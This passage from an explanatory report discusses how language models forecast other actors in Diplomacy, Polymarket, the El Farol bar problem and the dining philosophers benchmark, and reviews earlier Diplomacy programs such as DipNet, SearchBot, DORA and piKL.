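Ni and colleagues increased the training set for Qwen3-8B from 20,000 examples to 320,000. In the movement phases of Diplomacy, the model's accuracy rose from 30.8% to 87.7% when it was given everyone's orders, but only from 1.8% to 1.9% when it was given just its own. It came close to mastering the game's rules from examples, without a map, but its whole-board forecasts of other people's moves hardly improved. More data helped these forecasts more on Polymarket, where accuracy with only the agent's orders rose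 from 60.2% to 65.2%.

Model size made almost no difference. With 20,000 examples and only the agent's orders, a 0.6-billion-parameter model got 20.5% of Diplomacy boards right, and an 8-billion-parameter model got 20.8%.

Adding a record of past moves, which might reveal who is allied with whom, did not consistently improve forecasts. With one previous phase, the score of a fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B rose from 19.9% to 22.2%, but with ten phases it fell to 20.8%. GPT-6-Sol's score rose from 7.5% to 11.9% and then fell to 9.8%, while GPT-6-Luna's got steadily worse. None of the gains came from movement phases.

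Models predicted the board somewhat better when asked to write down the other players' orders first. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 20.8% to 22.9%, and that of GPT-6-Sol, the prompted model, rose from 7.5% to 11.9%. Having the rules engine work out the consequences of GPT-6-Sol's predicted orders raised its score further, to 17.1%. So part of GPT-6-Sol's difficulty was in applying the rules, and an agent with access to a reliable simulator should use it.

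The main experiments left out negotiation, which is how Diplomacy players usually learn about one another's plans. In a side experiment on games with messages, the researchers showed the models the messages the agent had sent or received in the current phase. A fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B scored 18.3% without the messages and 18.2% with them. GPT-6-Sol improved from 8.9% to 11.1%, but it also reached 10.2% when the researchers blanked out the text. In 44% of cases there were no messages, and the models never saw earlier correspondence, so the experiment doesn't show how much negotiation could reveal.

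### Several steps ahead

Planning usually requires predicting more than one step ahead. To do this, a model has to use each prediction as the starting point for the next, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes how small errors then affect every later prediction.

Ni and colleagues ran 500 such chains in Diplomacy, each five phases long. When Qwen3-8B had everyone's orders at each step, its F1 score on the fifth board was 97.9 if it started each step from the true board and 94.1 if it built on its own predictions. When it had only the agent's orders, the scores were 86.5 and 55.4. No model building on its own predictions with only the agent's orders got the fifth board completely right in any of the 500 chains.

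Prediction errors also build up in worlds with one actor. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a robot planner saw only the first observation and then relied on its own predictions. Looking five steps ahead, it succeeded in 23% of episodes, compared with 30% when it observed the real outcome after each step and planned again. With thirty-step predictions, the same change raised success from 36% to 52%. Fresh observations help, but they don't make up for a weak model.

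On Polymarket, the fine-tuned models usually did better with a single forecast for 24 hours ahead than with a chain of 24 hourly forecasts. With only the agent's orders, Qwen3-8B got 59.0% of directions right using a single forecast and 57.0% using the hourly chain. Neither approach predicted the size of the change well, and no model had a smaller average error than a forecast that the price would not change.

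### Actions never taken

To choose between two actions, an agent has to predict the result of each, including the one it won't take. Market records can't show what would have happened after a different order, but the Diplomacy engine can compute it. Ni and colleagues replaced the agent's recorded orders with alternatives, kept everyone else's the same, and compared the predicted change with the actual one.

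In some cases, changing the agent's orders made no difference to the next board. Qwen3-8B still predicted a difference in 59.6% of those cases when given only the agent's orders, and in 29.4% when given everyone's. This is probably because the model implicitly fills in the others' moves separately for each version of the agent's orders, and fills them in differently. That is a mistake in a round of secret orders, because Russia can't react to a German order it hasn't seen. A planner could avoid the mistake by drawing one set of likely moves for the others and testing all its own options against that set.

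The prompted models didn't benefit from seeing everyone's orders. GPT-6-Sol predicted a difference where none existed in 40.4% of cases without the others' orders and in 83.3% with them. Some of these errors were noise, since the model often gave different answers when given the same prompt again.

### Plans that succeed only inside the model

These errors matter most when an agent relies on the model to plan. Ni and colleagues had DipNet play one country for ten phases from 500 starting positions, and counted a run as a success if the country ended with at least as many supply centres as it had at the start. When DipNet acted directly in the real game, it succeeded 65.0% of the time.

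DipNet then played inside each language model, which received only DipNet's orders and had to simulate the rest of the game. Inside Qwen3-8B, DipNet succeeded 82.8% of the time, compared with 42.2% when the researchers replayed the same orders in the real game. For GPT-6-Sol, the figures were 83.6% and 39.8%.

The replay was a harsh test because the agent had to follow a script written for a board that no longer matched the real one, and any order that had become illegal did nothing. Even when Qwen3-8B had received everyone's orders, its plans succeeded only 50.6% of the time in the real game. They had succeeded 55.6% of the time inside the model, so the model's estimate was roughly accurate. With the others' orders hidden, the model overstated the plans' success by 40 percentage points. A real agent would replan every turn and do better than the script, but it would still start each turn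 too optimistic about its options.

Comparing more options doesn't fix this. In another test, the agent generated up to ten candidate sets of orders at each movement phase and used a Qwen3-1.7B model, trained on 320,000 examples, to pick the best. When the model was given everyone's orders, it chose nearly as well as the rules engine. When it was given only the agent's orders, its choices gained almost nothing, even though the predicted gain kept rising with the number of candidates. Noisy estimates should produce this pattern. If ten options are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error, the highest estimate will be about one and a half standard deviations too high on average.

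All of these tests used opponents that ran DipNet and always made the same choice in the same position. People adapt, and may even act on a forecast in ways that make it wrong. It would be surprising if the models did better against people, but nobody has tested this in the same setup. The evidence also comes from only two domains, and neither is much like traffic, where a forecaster must predict the movements of several road users jointly.

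### Imagined games as practice

A world model with poor forecasts can still produce useful training material. Ni and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B by imitation learning to copy the orders DipNet gave in successful games. Some of these games ran in the rules engine, and others were simulated by a language model that received only DipNet's orders. They tested each trained policy from 200 starting positions.

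| Training games | Success in the real game (%) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 real | 47.5 |
| 1,000 imagined | 43.0 |
| 1,000 real and 1,000 imagined | 53.5 |
| 2,000 real | 54.0 |
| 2,000 imagined | 47.5 |

Adding 1,000 imagined games to 1,000 real ones helped about as much as adding 1,000 more real ones. With 200 test games, each percentage has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the small gaps in the table could be due to chance. Training on imagined games alone seems to have produced a weaker policy.

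The result is less odd given that planning requires predicting the board that actually comes up, while practice requires only a plausible one. DipNet's orders on a plausible board are worth copying whether or not the real opponents would have produced that board.

The fine-tuned world model was also a good starting point for training a player. A policy that started from the version trained on 320,000 examples and then learned to imitate 1,000 real games succeeded 59.5% of the time, compared with 61.0% for DipNet.

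### Do other studies agree?

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) found that GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, could use information about another player much better than it could infer it, as in Diplomacy. The model played a hide-and-seek game with the same structure as matching pennies. Its opponents were programs that learned from past rounds, so the researchers knew exactly what each one expected and how likely it was to make each move. On 54 decisions, the model chose the best action 66.7% of the time when it had to estimate the opponent's expectations itself, and 96.3% of the time when the researchers supplied the true ones. In a larger set of matches, its own estimates were less accurate than always answering 50%.

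Xie and colleagues are a little more hopeful about training. They fine-tuned a small model to forecast an opponent's moves, leaving the description of the opponent out of half the examples. When given only the history of play, this model had a 32% lower forecast error than one trained with the description in every example. But the experiment involved only one opponent with two possible moves.

Good results in a game are weak evidence that an agent forecasts well. In hide-and-seek, a seeker should look in the same place whether it forecasts a 51% or a 99% chance that the hider is there. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a language model identified a randomly playing opponent only 26% of the time. It still played close to optimally because constant defection was a good reply to any opponent, so it didn't need a forecast.

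Making explicit predictions about others helped agents slightly in Diplomacy, but *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) found that it usually did harm in simulated housework. Two agents shared tasks such as moving plates to a kitchen, and couldn't send each other plans. Requiring each agent to predict its partner's next action lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons. With DeepSeek V3.2 and no other information about the partner, success fell from 82.3% to 75.2%. The researchers suspect that agents skipped jobs because they wrongly expected the partner to do them. Letting an agent see what its partner was doing when both were in the same room reduced wasted effort for all four models tested, so agents should probably observe their partners instead of predicting their actions when they can.

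How well a model predicts others also depends on what the task requires of them. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had identical language-model agents choose targets at the same time without communicating. The agents predicted a teammate's choice more than 90% of the time when everyone had to pick the same target, but only about 30% of the time when they had to pick different ones.

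## What happens when all the actors reason alike?

The identical agents in *Theory of Scene* forecast one another well when they all had to pick the same target, and badly when they had to pick different ones. A puzzle the economist W. Brian Arthur published in 1994 helps explain the difference. In the puzzle, 100 people each decide every week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico, without knowing what the others have decided. Going is better than staying home if fewer than 60 people turn up, and worse otherwise.

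Suppose 100 people who want to avoid a crowded bar all forecast its attendance by the same method. If the forecast is 40, all 100 go. If it is 80, they all stay home. Any forecast that everybody shares and acts on turns out wrong, and more data or a better method won't help once everybody has it.

People who choose at random do much better. If each goes with probability 0.6, average attendance is 60, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 5. The bar is still too full on slightly more than half of all nights. With a probability of 0.55, it is too full on only about 18% of nights, but it has roughly five more empty places on average.

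This works only if the choices are independent. If the choices of any two people have a correlation of ρ, and each of N people goes with probability p, then

variance of attendance = Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With 100 people, even a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation from about 5 people to about 16.

Other forecasts are self-fulfilling. Suppose El Farol were dull when half empty and fun only with 60 people or more. If everyone forecast a crowd of 80, they would all go and be glad they did. Bank runs work the same way, but with a bad outcome: if all depositors expect the bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Reasoning alike helps actors who need to match one another but hurts those who need to spread out.

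### Language models at the bar

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, tested both kinds of game on ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B, a small model. By default, each copy saw only its own history and a summary of the last round. They then showed the copies more and more of one another's past choices. In games that reward agreement or shared discovery, this helped the group or made no difference. In El Farol, it made the group worse off. Copies tended to avoid whatever the agents they watched had just done, and when many agents avoid the same crowd, they all arrive together the following week.

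The El Farol result comes from one model and one congestion game. The researchers had adjusted the bar's capacity and description until attendance swung up and down instead of settling near zero. The result shows that such swings can happen, but not how common they are.

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had four agents each decide whether to go to a bar with room for two. Small models such as Claude 3 Haiku overfilled the bar in 53.8% of rounds, and larger ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 72.5%. Four agents deciding by coin flip would overfill it in 31.25% of rounds. The comparison between small and large models is shaky because the runs also differed in the personalities assigned to the agents and in how randomness was added.

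The coin-flip benchmark is also hard for self-interested players to meet. An agent scored a point for going when there was room or for staying away when there wasn't, and lost a point otherwise. With those payoffs, if all four agents play the same equilibrium strategy, each goes about 65% of the time and they overfill the bar in 57% of rounds. So the small models did about as badly as theory predicts for selfish players, and only the larger ones did clearly worse.

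Agents can overcrowd a bar even if their choices aren't correlated. When Mori and Johnson told all three agents in a smaller game to be optimistic, the agents overfilled a bar with room for one in 89% of rounds, yet their choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round. A shared bias towards going is enough to explain this, because three agents who each went 80% of the time, independently of one another, would overfill the bar about as often.

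Letting agents talk may not solve the problem either. Mori and Johnson describe an earlier experiment, *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), in which 20 agents exchanged messages and formed social groups, but attendance hovered slightly above the comfortable limit.

### How many steps ahead?

Level-k reasoning is a way of describing how far ahead an actor thinks. The standard illustration is a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player picks at random, so the average is 50. A level-1 player expects that and picks 33. A level-2 player expects a crowd of level-1 players and picks 22. In general,

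level-k guess = 50 × (2/3)ᵏ.

The guesses shrink towards zero, which is the Nash equilibrium. But zero is a poor guess against ordinary people, whose first guesses average about 37. The best guess is then about 25, so a player should think only slightly further ahead than the others.

At El Farol, it helps if people reason at different levels. If level-0 people flip coins, about 50 go. A level-1 person expects 50 and goes, a level-2 person expects everyone to go and stays at home, and a level-3 person expects an empty bar and goes. A crowd of mixed levels therefore splits to some extent between going and staying at home, while 100 copies of one model reasoning at the same level either all go or all stay at home.

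Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, asked 28 models for a guess in the guessing game, 50 times for each of three descriptions of their opponents. Of the 28, 21 clearly changed their guess with the opponent, with a median of 20 against humans and 0 against other AI models. Kim takes this as a sign of self-awareness, but the models could simply have drawn on texts about this famous game, which discuss both ordinary people and perfectly rational players, since the prompt told them which sort to expect. The models also seem to have slightly overestimated one another. The 21 models' guesses against AI opponents averaged about 5, so the target would have been about 4 if they had really played together.

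A model may play at a suitable level once without being able to adjust it. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes and concluded that each plays at a fixed level, which depends on its size. In a ten-round game about paying into a common pot, people start by giving roughly half their money and gradually give less as they learn what the others are like. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose. This is slightly at odds with Ilami and Heydari, whose agents came from the same model family and did respond to what others had done. Perhaps such models react to the last round without working out how everyone else will react to it.

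There is also some evidence that models vary less than people do. Teo's review *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) cites a simulated market in which language models behaved more uniformly than human traders. In *Not Yet* (2026), Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues held tournaments of Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields. People beat the models, whose strategies were simpler and more stereotyped.

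People don't always adapt to AI opponents. The human players in the Blotto tournaments hardly changed their strategies when they faced models. But *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) found that people playing the guessing game picked lower numbers against language models than against other people.

### Five philosophers, five forks

The dining philosophers problem, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra devised in the 1960s, is a smaller-scale example of actors needing to make different choices. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up their left fork, every fork is taken and nobody can eat. Engineers call this a deadlock, and it happens to computer programs that compete for files or memory.

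*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) turns the dining philosophers problem into a test for language models. Every philosopher is a copy of the same model and sees only its own two forks. At each step it can grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release what it holds or wait. An episode lasts at most 30 steps. It counts as a deadlock if all the forks are taken and nobody holds two, or if the steps run out before everyone has eaten enough.

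The first version, from February 2026, had eight conditions: three or five philosophers, moving at the same time or in turn, with or without messages. GPT-5.2, then a leading OpenAI model, played 20 episodes in each. Without messages, it never deadlocked when philosophers took turns. When they moved at the same time, it deadlocked in 25% of episodes with five philosophers and 95% with three. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attributed the deadlocks to convergent reasoning, in which the copies independently arrive at the same plan and carry it out at the same time.

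Letting the philosophers send messages raised GPT-5.2's deadlock rate with five philosophers from 25% to 65%. This was probably because each philosopher wrote its message and chose its action in the same reply, so by the time its neighbours read "I'll take the left fork", everyone had already moved. The philosophers also often did something other than what they had announced, so a neighbour who relied on a message could plan for the wrong action.

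### Why three fare worse than five

On the first step nobody can hold more than one fork. For all the forks to be taken, every philosopher must hold exactly one, which happens only if they all reach left or all reach right. If N philosophers each choose a side by flipping a coin,

P(deadlock on the first step) = 2 × (1/2)ᴺ.

That is 25% with three philosophers, 6.25% with five and 0.2% with ten, so a small table is a harder test. Hasan and BusiReddyGari dropped the three-philosopher condition from their revised version because agents that picked actions at random deadlocked there about 60% of the time. GPT-5.2's 95% deadlock rate in that condition is still worse than random play, but much less bad than it looks next to its 25% at the larger table.

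Identical agents that always respond in the same way to the same situation would deadlock on the first step at a table of any size, so comparing deadlock rates across table sizes gives a rough test of the convergent-reasoning explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and fast Google model, deadlocked in 90% of episodes with five philosophers but only 10% with ten. Its copies may have favoured one side, but they can't all have made the same choice every time.

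### Is the model or the set-up to blame?

The revised version, from June 2026, compares five models with random play. These are the results for five philosophers without messages:

| | Moving together: deadlocks (%) | Moving together: meals per step | Taking turns: deadlocks (%) | Taking turns: meals per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 0.446 | 0.0 | 0.115 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0 | 0.455 | 60.0 | 0.078 |
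| Grok 4.1 | 70.0 | 0.437 | 25.0 | 0.112 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7 | 0.271 | 0.0 | 0.093 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0 | 0.146 | 0.0 | 0.057 |
| Random actions | 13.3 | 0.303 | 0.0 | 0.048 |

When all the agents moved at once, no model avoided deadlock better than random play, although three produced more meals. The samples are small. GPT-5.2 deadlocked in five of 20 episodes (25%), which is compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 47%, so it may be no worse than random play. With messages, its deadlock rate rose to 65%, which is compatible with 43% to 82%. The rise probably wasn't luck, but it may not generalize, because a single round of messages made no detectable difference to Gemini.

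Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked about as often when agents took turns as when they moved simultaneously. With turns, it failed by waiting too often rather than colliding. It chose to wait in about 36% of its actions in those episodes, compared with 11% for Gemini, and time ran out.

Taking turns was also slower. GPT-5.2 managed about a quarter as many meals per step as it did when everyone moved together. This is partly because a step with turns seems to have been one philosopher's action instead of five, although the paper describes it both ways. If so, GPT-5.2 got slightly more meals per action by taking turns, 0.115 against 0.089, but four of the five philosophers were idle at each step.

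All of these results used one prompt. When Hasan and BusiReddyGari changed the instructions or the set-up for Gemini, the model that had done worst, the deadlocks often disappeared:

| Change for Gemini 2.5 Flash, all moving together | Deadlocks (%) | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 0.146 |
| One round of messages | 86.7 | 0.141 |
| Memory of the last five steps | 90.0 | 0.272 |
| Three rounds of messages before each move | 0.0 | 0.557 |
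| Told to think about what neighbours will do | 5.0 | 0.585 |
| Told to wait sometimes before grabbing | 0.0 | 0.275 |
| Told which fork to take first, by seat number | 0.0 | 0.733 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10.0 | 1.111 |

Hasan and BusiReddyGari now conclude that the set-up decides the outcome and the model's ability doesn't. Their results support the first claim well for Gemini, but the second is too strong. They tested only one of the changes that cut Gemini's deadlocks, the larger table, on another model, Llama, where it also helped. The models also differed a good deal under identical conditions. The instruction to think about neighbours is less neutral than it sounds, since it advised waiting if everyone seemed likely to grab at once. Still, one paragraph of instructions can remove the failure, so the failure is poor evidence of a deep inability to coordinate.

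The same researchers have tested newer models than those in DPBench, but the philosophers took turns in a shuffled order, so the results don't show how these models would do when all act at once. In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10% of 30 episodes with five philosophers, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30%, and GPT-5.4 in 53%. The prompts and rules differ from DPBench's, so GPT-5.4 isn't necessarily worse than GPT-5.2. A low deadlock rate also didn't guarantee success, since Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17% of episodes but no philosopher ate a meal.

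If the dining philosophers take turns, they can prevent deadlock by following a simple rule that no one picks up a first fork while their other fork is taken. Deadlock requires every philosopher to hold one fork, and the last to pick one up would have to break the rule. If they all move at once, the rule doesn't help on the first step because everyone sees that all the forks are free.

### How similar agents can avoid colliding

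All the remedies for these collisions give similar agents some reason to act differently, which computer scientists call symmetry breaking. The simplest is to randomize. Ethernet, the standard for wired computer networks, has long handled collisions by having each machine wait a random time before it sends again. Agents that randomize need no messages or names, but they waste opportunities. Gemini's philosophers produced fewer than half as many meals when told to wait sometimes as when given a seating rule.

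Relying on a language model to supply the randomness is also risky. Raising its temperature, a setting that makes its wording more varied, may leave the decision unchanged. Mori and Johnson found that flipping the final decision 15% of the time kept choices more varied than sampling at a higher temperature. It seems safest for ordinary software to draw the random number and for the agent to act on it.

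A convention can avoid the waste, provided everyone knows it. The seating rule in DPBench required even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. All the copies followed the same rule, but it gave neighbours different actions. A sign giving priority to uphill traffic at a one-lane bridge works the same way. Such rules can be unfair. The seating rule produced the most meals of any five-philosopher condition, but also the least even distribution of them.

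Agents that learn their own conventions often coordinate poorly with partners they didn't train with. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and rely on hints from one another. Through self-play, a team might learn that "this card is green" also means "play it now". A partner from another training run may have learned something else, so agents that score highly with their own team often do badly when paired with agents from other runs, a test called cross-play. In Diplomacy, too, players can clash because they follow different equilibria, even when each equilibrium is sensible.

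Hu and colleagues train an agent to interpret past moves as if the other players had chosen them at random, while expecting sensible moves from now on. In the card game Hanabi, a hint that a card is green then means only that it is green. They prove that separate training runs should all arrive at the same policy, and their agents scored 20.92 out of 25 in Hanabi without any private code. The proofs cover games in which one player acts at a time. A shared policy also wouldn't by itself solve the philosophers' problem, because they still need something like a seat number to tell them apart.

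Another option is to assign different roles in advance, for example by making one agent responsible for requests and another for deliveries. Where agents compete for a resource, a lock can control access to it. In the dining philosophers problem, for example, a program can give a philosopher both forks or neither while everyone else waits. Locks are reliable if nobody can bypass them, but they limit how many agents can act at once, and an agent that takes a lock and then stalls can hold up everyone else.

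Messages can also work if agents exchange them before anyone commits. In the three-round version of DPBench, copies of Gemini could read one another's plans and revise their own before acting. They did what they had announced about 76% of the time, which was evidently enough for them to coordinate. The extra rounds took four to five times as many model calls, and a car at a junction may not have time for them.

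Finally, actors can coordinate by following an outside signal, such as a traffic light. Suppose an app picks 59 of Arthur's 100 people at random each week and invites them to El Farol. Those invited want to go because only 58 others are coming, and the rest want to stay at home because a sixtieth guest would find the bar too full. Nobody gains by ignoring the app if everyone else follows it, so game theorists call this arrangement a correlated equilibrium. Random selection also shares the places fairly over time.

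The app works because it gives different people different instructions. If it told all 100 people that the bar would be quiet tonight, the bar would fill up. A price forecast shared by many similar trading agents could cause the same kind of rush. This kind of coordination also needs an operator whom everyone will obey, which is easier to arrange for copies of one model inside a company than for agents that belong to rivals.

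## How did specialised programs learn to play Diplomacy against people?

No coordinator tells Diplomacy players who should attack and who should give way. Two allies must each guess what the other will order, and they often fail if they follow different conventions. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers, most of them at Meta (formerly Facebook), built a series of programs for the game. DipNet imitated human players, and SearchBot added planning. DORA learned without any human games, which worked very well with two players but badly with seven. Diplodocus and Cicero then combined planning with human conventions.

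Most of the results below use the same scoring system. An outright winner gets 100%. In a draw, each player's score is the square of its number of supply centres, divided by the sum of all the players' squares. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would get 66%, 23% and 11%. The seven players' scores always add up to 100%, so the average is 14.3%.

### Copying people

Earlier Diplomacy programs relied on handwritten rules. The best of them, Albert, estimated how likely each order was to succeed and kept track of which powers it could trust. Paquette and colleagues instead trained DipNet on records of 156,468 human games. DipNet reads the board and the previous round's orders, which give clues about alliances. It chooses orders one unit at a time, so each can fit the ones before it. One DipNet playing against six Alberts won 28.9% of its games, while one Albert playing against six DipNets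 won 5.8%.

However, a network trained only to imitate strong players can end up weaker than they are. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that a chess network trained to copy players rated 1900 to 1999 plays worse than they do, except perhaps in very fast games. Networks that copy top Go players are also weaker than those players. This is probably because strong players look ahead, whereas the networks only reproduce what people tend to do in similar positions.

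Paquette and colleagues also tried to improve DipNet through self-play. The new version won 14.0% of games when it played alone against six copies of the original, while the original won 6.2% against six copies of the new version. But self-play made it worse at helping other players. The share of its supports for other powers' units that made the difference between success and failure fell from 10.2% to 5.3%. In human games the figure was 7.7% without messages and 23.6% with private ones, so private messages seem to make cooperation far more effective.

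### One round of search

Gray and colleagues gave their program, SearchBot, a way to look ahead. They first trained a network, which they called the blueprint, on 46,148 games to imitate only the moves of players with above-average ratings. A second output of the same network estimates each player's final score from the board position.

On each turn, SearchBot uses the blueprint to choose candidate actions for every player. These are the player's most likely sets of orders, usually five for each unit the player controls. To evaluate a joint action, the program works out the resulting board, simulates another two or three movement phases with the blueprint playing all seven countries, and estimates the final scores. These simulations are called rollouts. Regret matching uses the scores to approximate an equilibrium among the candidates, and SearchBot follows its own strategy in that equilibrium.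 The search improves only the current turn, because it assumes that everyone will play like the blueprint afterwards.

Gray and colleagues published the results of one search of the opening turn. The blueprint gave a 62% probability to Turkey moving its army in Smyrna to Constantinople, with the usual orders for its other two units. After 512 iterations, the search gave this plan a probability of 3%, and gave 83% to the same plan with the army going instead to Armenia, on the Russian border. An estimated difference of only about one percentage point in Turkey's final score caused this almost complete change.

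SearchBot then played 116 anonymous games on webDiplomacy. Its score was 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points, which put it nearly four standard errors above average. It won 16 games outright, drew 43 and lost 57, and ranked 17th of 901 players on the site's rating system for games without messages. The researchers fixed bugs and updated the model during the three months of play, so these results cover more than one version of the program.

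SearchBot was weakest in endgames. When one power was about to win unless the others united against it, SearchBot sometimes kept attacking the players it needed as allies. In some of these positions, none of the actions it considered could have prevented the loss. Players have more units late in the game, so a short list of likely orders covers a smaller share of the possible ones.

### Why not just respond to predicted human play?

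A program with a good model of what people do could simply play the best response to that model. Gray and colleagues built such an agent, BRBot, which uses the same candidate actions and rollouts as SearchBot but assumes that the other six players follow the blueprint on the current turn too.

When the other six players were copies of the blueprint, as BRBot assumes, BRBot scored 69.3% and SearchBot scored 52.7%. But a single BRBot scored 11.1% against six SearchBots, while a single SearchBot scored 17.2% against six BRBots. SearchBot gains less than BRBot from predictable opponents but does better against opponents that also plan.

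People might learn to exploit a program after playing it many times. To test this, Gray and colleagues invited the players who finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to play repeatedly against six copies of the same program. Over 35 games against each program, the experts' average scores were 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against the blueprint and 5.7% against SearchBot. They scored points against SearchBot only when they played France.

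SearchBot's developers also trained a program to find its weaknesses. SearchBot was too slow to train against directly, so they trained a network to imitate it and then trained an opponent against six copies of the imitation. The opponent scored at least 42%, compared with at least 54% against the blueprint, so the imitation was still highly exploitable. SearchBot is probably less exploitable than the imitation, which doesn't search, but the test didn't measure by how much.

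### DORA learns without people

DORA, which Bakhtin and colleagues introduced in 2021, learns which actions to consider by playing against itself, because it has no model of human play to suggest them. It starts with untrained networks and, on every turn, solves a small game limited to candidate actions. It uses the solutions to train one network to propose better candidates and another to estimate the value of positions.

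The network may never generate a strong but unusual action, so DORA takes good actions it already has, picks a place on the map and changes the orders of nearby units. If a variation does better against the current solution, DORA adds it to the candidates and solves the game again. Game theorists call this approach double oracle. Changing a few orders in a sensible plan worked much better than drawing whole sets of orders at random.

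The researchers first tested DORA on a popular two-player version, France against Austria, which keeps the full map and nearly all the rules. Top human players could practise against DORA as often as they liked before the official games. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, which is much harder to play. Its average score was 87%, or 78% after a statistical adjustment for luck, which is still clearly superhuman.

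Even so, an opponent trained specifically to exploit DORA in the two-player game beat it about 90% of the time. When DORA searched for new actions during play as well as in training, the opponent still won 86% of the time.

### Superhuman with two players, stranded with seven

DORA's results in the seven-player game looked very different. Each row shows the average score of one agent playing against six copies of another:

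| Lone agent | Against six DipNets (%) | Against six SearchBots (%) | Against six DORAs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| SearchBot | 49.4 | – | 1.1 |
| DORA | 22.8 | 11.0 | – |

Six DORAs easily beat both programs trained on human games. But a single DORA scored below average against six SearchBots, and less than half of what a single SearchBot scored against six DipNets. If DORA were simply the stronger player, it should have done well both as a group and alone.

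Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to several incompatible equilibria. Suppose two allies want to capture a defended province, which requires one to attack while the other supports. They could follow a convention that the northern unit attacks, or that the southern unit does. Either is an equilibrium, but if the allies follow different conventions, they may both attack and block each other, or both support an attack that nobody makes.

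If one player follows the southern convention and the other six follow the northern one, each of the six can cooperate with five others, but the lone player can't cooperate with anybody. The same is true of a lone northern player among six southern ones. So a player whose convention nobody else follows is at a disadvantage, even if neither convention is better than the other.

The most direct evidence comes from two DORAs trained in the same way but with different random numbers. One copy from the first run scored 7.5% against six from the second, and one copy from the second scored 3.2% against six from the first. A difference in strength can't explain both results, since the stronger program should score above 14.3% against six copies of the weaker one.

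The two-player game doesn't have this problem because it is zero-sum, so it doesn't matter which equilibrium self-play finds. Self-play without human games has also produced superhuman programs for six-player poker, perhaps because poker offers few opportunities to cooperate.

Starting from human play helped. Bakhtin and colleagues trained another agent by self-play, but they began with networks trained on human games and kept taking candidate actions from the human model during training. The agent scored 36.3% against six SearchBots, but only 3.2% against six DORAs. Self-play can evidently make an agent stronger among players with human habits, as long as its own play stays close enough to those habits.

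### A penalty for straying from human play

Jacob and colleagues turned that condition into a formula. Their method, piKL, searches for actions with high expected scores but penalizes policies that differ from a model of human play. For each player i, it maximizes

Uᵢ = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ).

Here πᵢ is the player's policy, π₋ᵢ is everyone else's, uᵢ is the player's expected score, and τᵢ is the human model, or anchor policy. The number λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

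D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a) / τ(a)], summed over all actions a.

It is zero if the two policies are identical, and it becomes large if the player often chooses actions that people almost never take.

Let Q(a) be the expected score from action a, given the others' policies. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't improve the total, so Q(a) − λ ln[π(a)/τ(a)] must be the same for every action. Rearranging gives

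π(a) = τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) ÷ the sum of τ(a′) exp(Q(a′)/λ) over all actions a′.

The formula starts with the human probabilities and increases the probability of actions with higher expected scores. Q(a) depends on the other players' policies, which follow the same formula, so piKL recalculates all the policies repeatedly until they settle.

Suppose that people in a given position attack a neighbour 80% of the time and support it 20% of the time. The program expects a final score of 0.20 from attacking and 0.25 from supporting. With λ = 1, it supports the neighbour 21% of the time, which is almost the human rate. This rises to 29% with λ = 0.1 and 97% with λ = 0.01. The program therefore imitates people when λ is large and mostly ignores their habits when λ is very small. However, it never chooses an action to which the human model assigns zero probability, however good that action is.

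A moderate penalty can also improve forecasts. Suppose an imitation network assigns a 5% probability to a certain blunder, which would lower the player's final score by 0.3. With λ = 0.1, the forecast falls to about 0.3%. If real players look ahead well enough to avoid the blunder, the new forecast is more accurate.

Jacob and colleagues found this effect in chess and Go, where ordinary tree search guided by a human model works in a similar way. In chess, adding search to the model for players rated 1900 to 1999 raised the share of moves it predicted correctly from 53.2% to 54.3%. In Go, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. The gains were small, but some settings that improved prediction also beat the original model in more than 90% of games. In Diplomacy, piKL predicted human actions about as well as imitation did and played much better.

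### Diplodocus

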